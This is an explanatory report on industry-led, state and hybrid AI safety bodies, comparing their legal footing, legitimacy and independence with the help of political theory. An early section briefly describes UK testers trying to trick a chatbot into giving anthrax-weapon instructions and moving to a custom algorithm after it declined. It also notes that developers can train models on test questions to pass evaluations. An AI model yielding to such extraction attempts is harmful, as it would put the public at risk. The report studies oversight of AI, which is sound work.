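# Legitimacy and independence of industry-led and government-created AI safety bodies

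## What are AI safety bodies, and who runs them?

AI safety bodies are organizations that try to find out how dangerous the most capable AI models are and how their makers could reduce the danger. They test models, write standards, pass on warnings and pay for research. AI companies run some of them, governments run others, and a few are run partly by each. Almost all date from 2023 or later, and very few can order a company to do anything.

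The models in question are called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The cutoff is partly a matter of choice. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, bases membership on the definition on its *Our mission* page, which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. The association deliberately made the definition broad so that more companies than the current leader could take part.

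### What the bodies do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, describes one at a government building on Parliament Square in London. Four experts from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon out of anthrax. When the chatbot declined, they turned to a custom algorithm.

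Testers call this kind of adversarial work red-teaming. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, list three other methods. Automated assessments measure a model's abilities across many subjects. Uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what a person, including one with bad intentions, could do alone. Agent evaluations, which test systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are still hard to do well. Sayash Kapoor, who researches these evaluations, explains in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that when an agent books a flight, older methods check whether it booked the right one and so miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

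A good test result does not certify that a system is safe. Kore and Dhawan point out that UK AISI does not declare any system safe, and that it keeps some of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for its tests. They also relay criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, that a developer can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that flatter it, and that a small change to a product can alter its behavior enough to make an earlier result irrelevant. If developers can influence results this much, it matters a good deal who picks the tests and who reports on them.

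Standards are written descriptions of how to do something, such as how to run a red-teaming exercise or what to check before release. Companies may adopt them voluntarily, or a law may require them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes a range from light-touch drafting of procedures in Japan and the United States to European Union standards that feed directly into regulation. The Frontier Model Forum lists best practices and support for standards first among its three mandates.

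In April 2026, three rival developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an older one, and the companies wanted to catch outsiders who did it against their terms of service. They argue that such copies may lack safeguards, for example against helping someone create a pathogen. US officials estimate that the copies also cost the companies billions of dollars a year. The Forum's work here therefore serves both the public and its members, and an outsider cannot easily work out how much it serves each. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 members led by the chipmaker Nvidia, has a broader scheme. It would collect confidential reports of security incidents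 and near misses, notify the organizations affected and publish recommendations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI*.

Companies and governments also fund research. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that it was funding 60 projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Two months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had named new grant recipients for its AI Safety Fund.

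### Testing is not regulation

Regulation here means the power to compel or forbid, including the power to make a company hand over a model, repair it or keep it off the market. The Associated Press draws a comparison with car safety, where the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both tests and regulates. It crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. Most government AI institutes can only test, and they depend on developers for access to the models.

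Araujo and colleagues count "no regulatory powers" among the defining features of the British, American and Japanese institutes. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the EU's AI Act. A 2024 survey by the European think tank CFG, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, identified it as the only body of its kind with regulatory powers. CFG saw drawbacks as well as benefits in this. An office that enforces rules against companies may find it harder to win their trust. Testers without legal powers have little besides that trust to rely on.

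In the United States, the line between testing and regulation is disputed. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers may let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The order rules out compulsory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts the order with a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the government missed the review deadline.

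That would be regulation, but it is still a proposal. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a Congress in transition after the Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. One Democratic representative was reworking a separate bill to add disclosure and audit requirements, and a group of business leaders was asking for the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

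### Industry-led, state and hybrid bodies

The simplest way to sort these organizations is by who founded them and who governs them.

An industry-led body is one that AI companies founded, govern and mainly fund. The clearest case is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board, and their membership fees fund it. Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2025, according to its *Membership* page. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and commit to at least three years of financial support.

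A state institute is a body that a government creates to test AI models and study their safety, usually without the power to block those models. UK AISI is the template for many of the others. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, called it "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest".

In a hybrid body, the state and private parties share the founding, funding, staffing or powers. One example is the AI Consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department. In it, some 280 companies, universities and other organizations work on how to measure AI systems. When NIST renamed and reorganized the consortium in 2026, it assigned one task group to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then go into the private standard-setting process.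 The consortium's earlier achievements are hard to judge because NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes a British hybrid of that name, in which intelligence agencies and government departments work with universities and private firms.

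| Body | Kind | Founder | Year | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry-led | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 2023 | Best practices and information sharing |
| UK AISI | State | UK government | 2023 | Evaluations and safety research |
| The US center (now CAISSI) | State | US Commerce Department | 2023 | Evaluations and voluntary standards |
| Japan AISI | State | Japanese government | 2024 | Evaluation methods and standards |
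| EU AI Office | State, with regulatory powers | European Commission | 2024 | Enforcement of the AI Act |
| NIST AI Consortium | Hybrid | NIST, with outside members | 2024 (announced 2023) | Measurement methods and draft standards |
| LASR | Hybrid | UK government, with universities and firms | 2024 | Research on AI security |

The three groups are a rough classification. UK AISI counts as a state institute, although its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The institute advertises her background as a strength. Non-profit and commercial evaluators, which companies hire or invite in, do not fit neatly into any of the groups. It is also unclear where a planned new body will belong. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body similar to the self-regulator that oversees American brokers (The Straits Times,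 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The brokers' body answers to a public regulator, but the three companies planned to start theirs without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### How they came about

The British government acted first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The four companies launched the Forum on July 26, the day Axios published *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers* (2023). In November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The EU and Singapore gave the role to existing or already planned bodies, while Canada and France planned new ones.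 At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco that November. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

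The word "safety" has dropped out of several names. Britain replaced it with "security" in February 2025 and took bias and freedom of speech out of the institute's remit. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A new name doesn't necessarily change the daily work much, but both governments evidently felt free to change their institute's purpose when their priorities changed.

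### Legitimacy and independence

Legitimacy is the justified right to set or apply standards for others. Social scientists also use the word for people's belief in that right, which can be mistaken. Independence is freedom from outside control. A law or contract can protect it formally, and a body can show it in practice, for example by publishing a finding that its funders would have preferred to keep quiet. A body can have legitimacy or independence without the other, though people often discuss them together.

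A food inspector appointed by a town council under a public-health law has legitimacy, because the law gives her the right to grade kitchens. But if her husband owns the largest restaurant in town, she lacks independence, and nobody should put much trust in the grade she gives it. A retired chef with no ties to anyone might start posting his own grades on restaurant doors. He is independent and may well be the better judge, but he lacks legitimacy because nobody gave him the right to grade kitchens.

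Suppose the inspector's husband then sells the restaurant. She no longer has a stake in the trade, but the mayor can still dismiss her, and he wants no bad news before the tourist season. Similarly, an AI safety body that is protected from industry pressure may still be exposed to government pressure, or the reverse.

The independence of an AI safety body depends on its ties to companies and politicians. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, gives a fairly concrete test of independence for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The companies should not own or govern the evaluating organization or have other significant business with it. The evaluators should keep full editorial control, and no payment should depend on what they find.

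The US center has raised concerns about political influence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a news report that the administration was planning in October 2026 to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A month later, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They did not claim that anyone had altered a finding. Critics fear that the White House could politicize the center's decisions and soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money.

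Capture is a persistent shift in a public body's decisions toward the interests of those it oversees. A single decision that suits a company is not capture, since the company may have been right. Capture can also happen without a bribe or an order. An institute that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and Araujo and colleagues report a concern that relations with industry, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality. When the US center was renamed in 2025, the Commerce Department made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, though the center must also look for dangers in the same companies' models.

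## On what legal authority does each body rest?

The document that founds a body usually determines what it may do and who can abolish it. The Frontier Model Forum rests on private agreements among companies. UK AISI and the US center rest on decisions by members of a government, which their successors can reverse. The EU AI Office rests on legislation, as does South Korea's institute, though more weakly. These differences may matter less for daily testing, because developers agree to most of it, but they matter when a developer refuses a test or a new government takes over.

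### The Forum: agreements among companies

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues, chambers of commerce and other trade associations. Such an organization promotes the common interests of a line of business, whereas a 501(c)(3) charity must serve a public purpose. Trade associations may lobby, but the Forum says that it does not and that it provides public benefits.

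No legislature or ministry gave the Frontier Model Forum a task. In its launch announcement, *Our purpose*, the four founding companies promised to set up a charter, a governance structure and funding, with a working group and an executive board leading the effort. They also promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds, but the Forum's current account of its governance doesn't mention one.

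Any authority the Forum has over its members comes from the terms on which they join. Besides the conditions already described, the Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria require an applicant to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models. The applicant must also show that it supports outside evaluations and that its internal safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. These conditions are fairly demanding, but the published criteria name no penalty for a member that later stops meeting them and give the Forum no power to hold back a member's model.

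Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders by 2024, according to *Chris Meserole*, BBB National Programs' short biography of the Forum's director. Developers outside the membership have no obligations to the Forum. The board or members of such an association can normally vote to dissolve it, so the companies that created the Forum could also end it. A government could not close it with an executive order, but general law still applies to it, including antitrust rules on agreements between competitors.

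### UK AISI: a decision by ministers

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it without legislation, which they can do for a unit inside their own department. Its founding document is a policy paper that describes its aims and methods but gives it no legal powers, so a developer can legally refuse to hand over a model.

Any minister who wants to change the institute can do so the same way. The government needed no vote in 2025 to replace "safety" with "security" in the institute's name and narrow its remit, and it could merge the institute into another unit or close it without one. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to make the institute an arm's-length body, meaning a public organization with some distance from ministers, but the institute still has no statute of its own.

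UK AISI's informal footing has not obviously made it weak. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it has more influence across its government than the US center has in Washington. It contributes to regulators' work and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. If Transformer is right, a body can have a good deal of influence without a formal footing, at least while ministers want to listen to it.

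### The US center: one office, three names

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, gave NIST the job of writing guidelines for testing AI. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results to the government. Two days later the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which it placed inside NIST. The institute had no power of its own to enforce the reporting requirement.

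Congress has never passed a law establishing the center, as FedScoop points out, though it funds the center each year. American law treats authorizing a body, which means defining it and its powers in a statute, as separate from appropriating money for it. Without a statute of its own, the center works under the general authority of NIST, whose founding statute has a section on AI standards and measurement. That section allows research, voluntary guidelines and agreements with willing companies, but it does not allow NIST to order a developer to do anything.

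President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed another order on AI. Section 5 of that order (Federal Register, 2025) required three presidential advisers to review what agencies had done under the Biden order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reporting duty. The institute survived because the Commerce Department could keep running it under NIST's general authority, but it now depended on what the new Commerce Secretary wanted.

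The Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI through a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S* (2025), dated June 3. When the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. These agreements are the center's only means of access to unreleased models, so a secretary who can rewrite the center's instructions can also reopen the terms of that access.

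The third name followed the White House's executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It applies the term to all AI, though researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human.

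The order has little legal effect beyond changing vocabulary. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as covering the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and agencies need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose wording for a statutory definition. A president cannot change a statute's wording by order, so the old term stays in the US Code until Congress acts. The center's name was not in any statute, and by October 12 CNA was using the present name, CAISSI.

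NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties. The center is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also to assess foreign systems for back doors and hidden influence, and to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. A testing laboratory would not normally have that last duty, but the center has it because the executive branch alone decides the center's purpose.

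The center is not legally independent, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. It sits inside NIST, the head of NIST was its acting director in November 2026, and no statute protects its leadership, budget or findings.

The center's lack of authority showed in 2026, when the government restricted some frontier models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the center was only peripherally involved in these decisions, although it appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline. Other officials in the department administer export controls, under a different body of law. The center therefore had no share in the department's power to block models, and no official had a legal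 duty to heed its test results.

### The bills to write the center into law

Congress has tried before to establish the center by statute. In 2024 the House science committee approved H.R. 9497, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu to establish a center for AI "advancement and reliability" (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*), but the bill did not become law.

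Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the current attempt, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026. Its first co-sponsor was a Democrat, Valerie Foushee. The committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The vote was 29 to 0.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is a replacement text dated June 22, which the committee amended further before the vote. It would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST within 60 days, though the entry for the table of contents still reads "Standards and Innovation". The secretary would appoint the director within three months. Within 180 days, the center would have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, based on their implications for national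 or economic security.

Most of the duties match what the center already does. Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The center would help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards and would assess whether companies adopt them. The list omits the center's present task of resisting foreign regulation, though the director could take other actions that the center's broad purposes require.

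New provisions would give the director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and allow the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The center had no such right in the disputes over Mythos and Fable. Information that a company gave the center for its work would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could make it public only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

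This last provision is defensible because a company that fears its test results will be used as evidence against it has good reason to avoid a voluntary tester. But it also means that regulators could not readily regulate a developer on the basis of a dangerous finding that depends on the developer's own disclosures. The text separately rules out any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority for the director.

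Transformer argues that a statute would help to insulate the center from political influence and stop a hostile administration from eliminating it. The second claim is more convincing. Under the bill, a secretary could no longer simply close the center or change its purpose, though the section would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. But the center would be nearly as easy to direct as it is now, because the substitute text sets no fixed term for the director, places no limits on dismissal, and makes publication of evaluations optional.

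The committee vote was still the latest recorded action in early August, according to Modern Action, a website that explains bills to the public. In late November the center was still using the name the executive branch had given it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to start again in the Democratic Congress that Lau and colleagues describe. The bill's $20 million a year is probably a smaller obstacle than the deadline, since the director of the White House science office and members of both parties have favored more resources for the center, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

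Other proposals overlap with this one. The April text of Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) opens with a section on the center. The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further than H.R. 9363. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would have the center certify private auditors and require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire one. The draft would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations, according to Transformer, but the center would gain a power it has never had, to decide who may conduct legally required audits. Gottheimer and Lawler's compulsory testing bill gives that role to the National Security Agency instead.

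### Two bodies with legislation behind them

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, much as a British minister might have. But a few months later, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act. This law gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models and directs it to use the AI Office to do so.

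The enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, through a software interface or by examining the source code. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model or have the developer withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

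The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the powers it exercises legally belong to the Commission as a whole. The commissioners could reorganize the office without new legislation, but Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act to remove those powers.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has weaker legal authority. The government opened it in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act the following month, and the institute gained a statutory basis when the act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 12 provides that the science minister "may" operate such an institute, and lists tasks such as analyzing risks and developing ways to evaluate AI. The ministry, not the institute, has the power to investigate companies and order corrections. Fines are at most 30 million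 won (roughly $20,000), which is tiny for a frontier developer.

H.R. 9363 would give the US center a recognized task but no power to compel, making its position closer to the Korean institute's than to the AI Office's. The bill is firmer than the Korean law in one respect, because under it the Commerce Secretary "shall" establish the center.

| Body | Founding act | Power to compel | Who can abolish it |
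|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Private incorporation by four companies, 2023 | None in law; membership terms apply only to members | Its board or member companies |
| UK AISI | Ministerial decision, 2023 | None | The UK government, without a vote in Parliament |
| US center, at present | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | None | The Commerce Secretary or the president; Congress, by law |
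| US center, under H.R. 9363 (not enacted) | Act of Congress | None | Congress; otherwise it lapses after five years |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 2024, with powers under the AI Act | Documents, access to models, corrective measures, withdrawal and fines, all through the Commission | The Commission can reorganize the office; Parliament and the Council can remove the powers |
| South Korea's institute | Government decision, 2024, with a basis in the AI Basic Act | None of its own; the ministry can investigate, order corrections and fine | The science minister, who may operate it but need not; the National Assembly can remove its legal basis |

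## What would make an AI safety body legitimate?

A body can be lawfully founded and still give outsiders no reason to accept its judgments. Political theorists have proposed several tests of when people ought to accept them. Most were thinking of governments, or of organizations like the World Trade Organization that make rules and impose consequences for breaking them. Of the four main bodies compared here, only the EU AI Office does anything similar. The Frontier Model Forum, UK AISI and the US center mostly test, advise and recommend, so they probably need less legitimacy than a government does. They still need some, because lawmakers can turn their advice into law and a minister may restrict a model based on a test result.

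### Tests from political theory

In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) argues that legitimacy gives people a reason to comply with policies that go against their interests, even when they could easily avoid punishment. The greater the sacrifice a policy requires, the more legitimacy it needs. He identifies two sources of legitimacy in modern democracies. Input legitimacy comes from institutions that respond to what the governed want, chiefly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the common problems of the governed.

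For Scharpf, output legitimacy requires good results and also arrangements, such as independent courts and regulators, that stop officials from serving themselves or special interests. These safeguards make it harder to get anything done, because they add actors with vetoes. He also denies that success on one dimension can fully make up for failure on the other. For an AI safety body, passing the input test would mean that elected politicians decide its purpose and can later change it. Passing the output test would mean that it finds real dangers, gets someone to fix them, and has some protection from companies and officials who would prefer it not to look.

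In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt (2010) argues that judging legitimacy only by input and output leaves out the process between them, and calls the missing part throughput legitimacy. It depends on whether decision-making is efficient, whether officials answer for their decisions, whether citizens can get information, and whether organized groups of citizens have some influence. An AI safety body could meet these criteria by publishing how it chooses what to test, giving reasons for disputed decisions, and listening to consumer groups and academics as well as developers before it settles on a standard.

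*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy that people may grant an organization, whether or not they are right to. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on an audience's self-interest, as when a developer welcomes testers because a clean result helps sales. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when a voter thinks that public officials ought to check dangerous products. Cognitive legitimacy rests on people understanding an organization and taking it for granted. Crash tests for cars have this kind, since few drivers wonder whether anyone should run them. AI safety bodies are too new to have it, and having three names in three years has probably made the US center harder to take for granted.

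The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane set a more complex standard for global institutions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They define legitimacy as the right to rule. People have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to obstruct them, whatever they think of a particular rule. They argue that lawful creation by governments is not enough to make an institution legitimate, because some governments are themselves illegitimate and weak states often have little practical choice but to agree.

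Buchanan and Keohane's standard begins with the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also not persist in serious injustices, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and must roughly follow its own procedures and goals. These last three conditions are matters of degree, and an institution that falls short on one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. Outsiders usually can't check these conditions directly, so Buchanan and Keohane put great weight on whether an institution gives outsiders the information they need to judge its performance and challenge its purpose. If it persistently refuses, they presume that it is illegitimate.

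### The tests applied to four bodies

Only the Frontier Model Forum's members have consented to its rules, which gives them the same reason to follow those rules that members of a club have. At the launch, the founding companies said only that they would consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design. On throughput legitimacy, the Forum deserves some credit for publishing its conditions of membership. But Buchanan and Keohane think that accountability requires standards, information about whether a body meets them, and sanctions if it does not. The published criteria include standards for members but no sanctions. On output legitimacy, the Forum can claim that rival companies now exchange warnings they might otherwise have kept to themselves.

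UK AISI does better on input. The technology secretary answers to Parliament for it. In July 2024, British voters replaced the government that founded the institute, and the new government kept it but changed its name and remit, which is roughly how input legitimacy should work. The change of remit counts against it on throughput, because ministers could drop bias and freedom of speech without having to consult anyone. Buchanan and Keohane allow for exceptions to openness, and the institute's secrecy about some of its test methods seems a reasonable one. Its output depends heavily on developers, who are free to ignore its findings.

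The US center gets its input legitimacy from an elected president, through the Commerce Secretary, and from Congress, which votes on its funding but has never defined its purpose. Its throughput record is mixed. In 2024 it published draft guidelines on the misuse of AI models and invited public comment, a procedure that Buchanan and Keohane recommend for global institutions. But in 2026 two former officials described informal reporting to the White House, which outsiders cannot easily review. As for output, the center was only marginally involved when the government restricted Anthropic's models, so even an excellent evaluation might not have affected the decision.

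The EU AI Office has the best claim to input legitimacy, because an elected parliament and the member states' governments passed the law it enforces. But Schmidt argues that people accept unelected regulators within a country because elected politicians can overrule them. In the EU, she thinks, the rules make overruling them almost impossible, and voters have no EU government to vote out. The AI Act has been easier to change than her argument suggests. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed several duties for high-risk systems (Social Europe, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, 2026).

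The AI Office also does fairly well on throughput. Thirteen independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose models, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants. Developers can also challenge its fines in court. Its enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so it is too early to say much about output. By Scharpf's reasoning, the office also needs more legitimacy than the other three bodies, because it can cost a company a lot of money.

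### Is election of the founders enough?

A simple argument for state institutes is that elected governments created them. According to Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024), Araujo and colleagues think government status gives the institutes "authority, legitimacy, and resources". This status also helps them get access to models and gives them more leverage over reluctant companies.

Scharpf thinks independent agencies may make policy choices only within legislation that states their purpose and means and that a later majority can repeal. Neither UK AISI nor the US center has such legislation, since no legislature voted to create them. However, both are part of government departments rather than independent agencies. Voters can remove the government, and the government can redirect the institute almost immediately.

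This gives the institutes a good claim to act for the government of the day, but a weaker claim to act for the public. Buchanan and Keohane point out that officials in any modern state make so many decisions voters never consider that popular control becomes nominal. Few people in Britain or the United States are likely to have chosen a party for its policy on AI testing.

The remaining argument is enough to justify a voluntary tester. A government doesn't need a special vote to hire experts, ask companies to let them examine a model, and take their advice. It would need a stronger justification to decide which models people may use. If ministers regularly blocked models on an institute's recommendation, developers and users could fairly ask for a law that set out the grounds for blocking them.

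A vote in Parliament or Congress would not make a safety institute accountable to people abroad. Developers release the same models in many countries, but a state institute answers to voters in only one. Buchanan and Keohane consider it a deep flaw in democracies, as usually understood, that governments respond to their own citizens and not to everyone their decisions seriously affect. The US center's duties include resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, so it may work against laws that voters in other democracies chose.

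Defenders of the institutes can reply that foreigners benefit from the tests anyway. If testers in London find that a chatbot will explain how to make an anthrax weapon, and the developer fixes it, people in Peru are safer too. This is a good reply for dangers that everyone shares, but a weaker one for dangers that differ from place to place. A British institute is unlikely to prioritize testing whether a model gives harmful medical advice in Quechua, and Quechua speakers have no way to make it do so.

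### Can an industry body earn legitimacy by its results?

The Forum and bodies like it are not elected, so their best argument for legitimacy is that they have the expertise and get results. They do have the expertise, since developers know their own models better than anyone else does, and a company might tell its rivals in confidence about a dangerous capability that it would never disclose publicly.

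The results are harder to establish, because a safety body succeeds mainly when something does not happen. If nobody uses a chatbot to build a pathogen this year, the Forum's recommended practices or the state institutes' tests may have helped, or pathogens may just be difficult to build. State institutes have this problem too, but they can fall back on at least a partial claim to input legitimacy.

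To verify the Forum's results, someone would have to find out whether members follow its practices and whether those practices are better than what the companies would have done anyway. The people best placed to know work for the Forum or its members, so they have a stake in the answer. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders in this position to someone buying a used car from a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect it. The buyer may not know of any fault but has good reason to suspect one.

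Some of this information is dangerous, as the industry would likely point out, and nobody should publish a working method for getting weapon instructions out of a chatbot. But the Forum could still disclose how often its members share warnings, how many members act on them, and whether any member has stopped meeting the conditions of membership, without revealing anything that would help someone cause harm.

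Disclosure would also need outsiders who can use it. In fields such as human rights and the environment, many independent groups each gather a little information about an institution. Its officials can't tell when someone will put the pieces together, and Buchanan and Keohane think this uncertainty gives them a reason to behave well. The effect is probably weaker in AI, where outside groups generally need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. A state institute with good access could do some of the checking instead, but the industry body would then owe part of its legitimacy to the state.

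### Who has no say

Civil society groups, such as charities, campaigners and unions, have no seats on the Forum's board, and state institutes can decide how much to listen to them. This affects which problems the bodies work on. Iyer describes a worry that the institutes' narrow focus on safety pushes other harms aside, and Araujo and colleagues name fairness and bias among the neglected subjects. Social Europe makes a similar complaint about the AI companies' safety agenda. A system that humans fully control can still take people's jobs or help an army choose its targets.

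Araujo and colleagues argue that existing sector agencies are better placed to handle most effects of AI, while the most advanced models change so quickly that governments need a dedicated body to keep up with them. A medical regulator knows more about hospitals than UK AISI does. But this argument depends on the sector agencies doing that work, which a specialist body cannot guarantee.

Smaller developers have less influence on the Forum than their larger competitors because its membership conditions exclude most of them. The Forum's definition of frontier models is deliberately broad, but that does little to help start-ups. Firms without frontier models arguably have little to contribute to a discussion of frontier risks, so excluding them is fair as long as the Forum's practices bind only its members. It would become unfair if governments or large customers began to expect the same practices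 from everyone.

Most countries are also absent from the ten-member international network of institutes, and they may want different things from AI policy than its members do. For example, Araujo and colleagues found that people in the field in India were thinking first about health, education and agriculture, though they also accepted that safety mattered.

Defenders of small groups say that large international organizations are often too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Araujo and colleagues suggest a compromise, also reported by Iyer, that would pair the institutes' technical work with international organizations that represent more countries. Buchanan and Keohane would want outsiders to have enough information to criticize an institution and some prospect of changing its aims, but would not insist that everyone affected take part. A network of ten could meet that standard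 without admitting new members.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys can show whether people believe a body has the right to oversee AI, but not whether it has that right. Respondents' answers mostly concern kinds of organization, since few are likely to have heard of the Forum or the US center.

Americans seem to prefer that independent experts, rather than the government or AI companies, test AI for safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey of US adults, 72% said independent experts should run these tests, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should run its own. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, since the shares add up to more than 100%. The word "independent" may have raised the experts' share a little, because people tend to view independence favorably.

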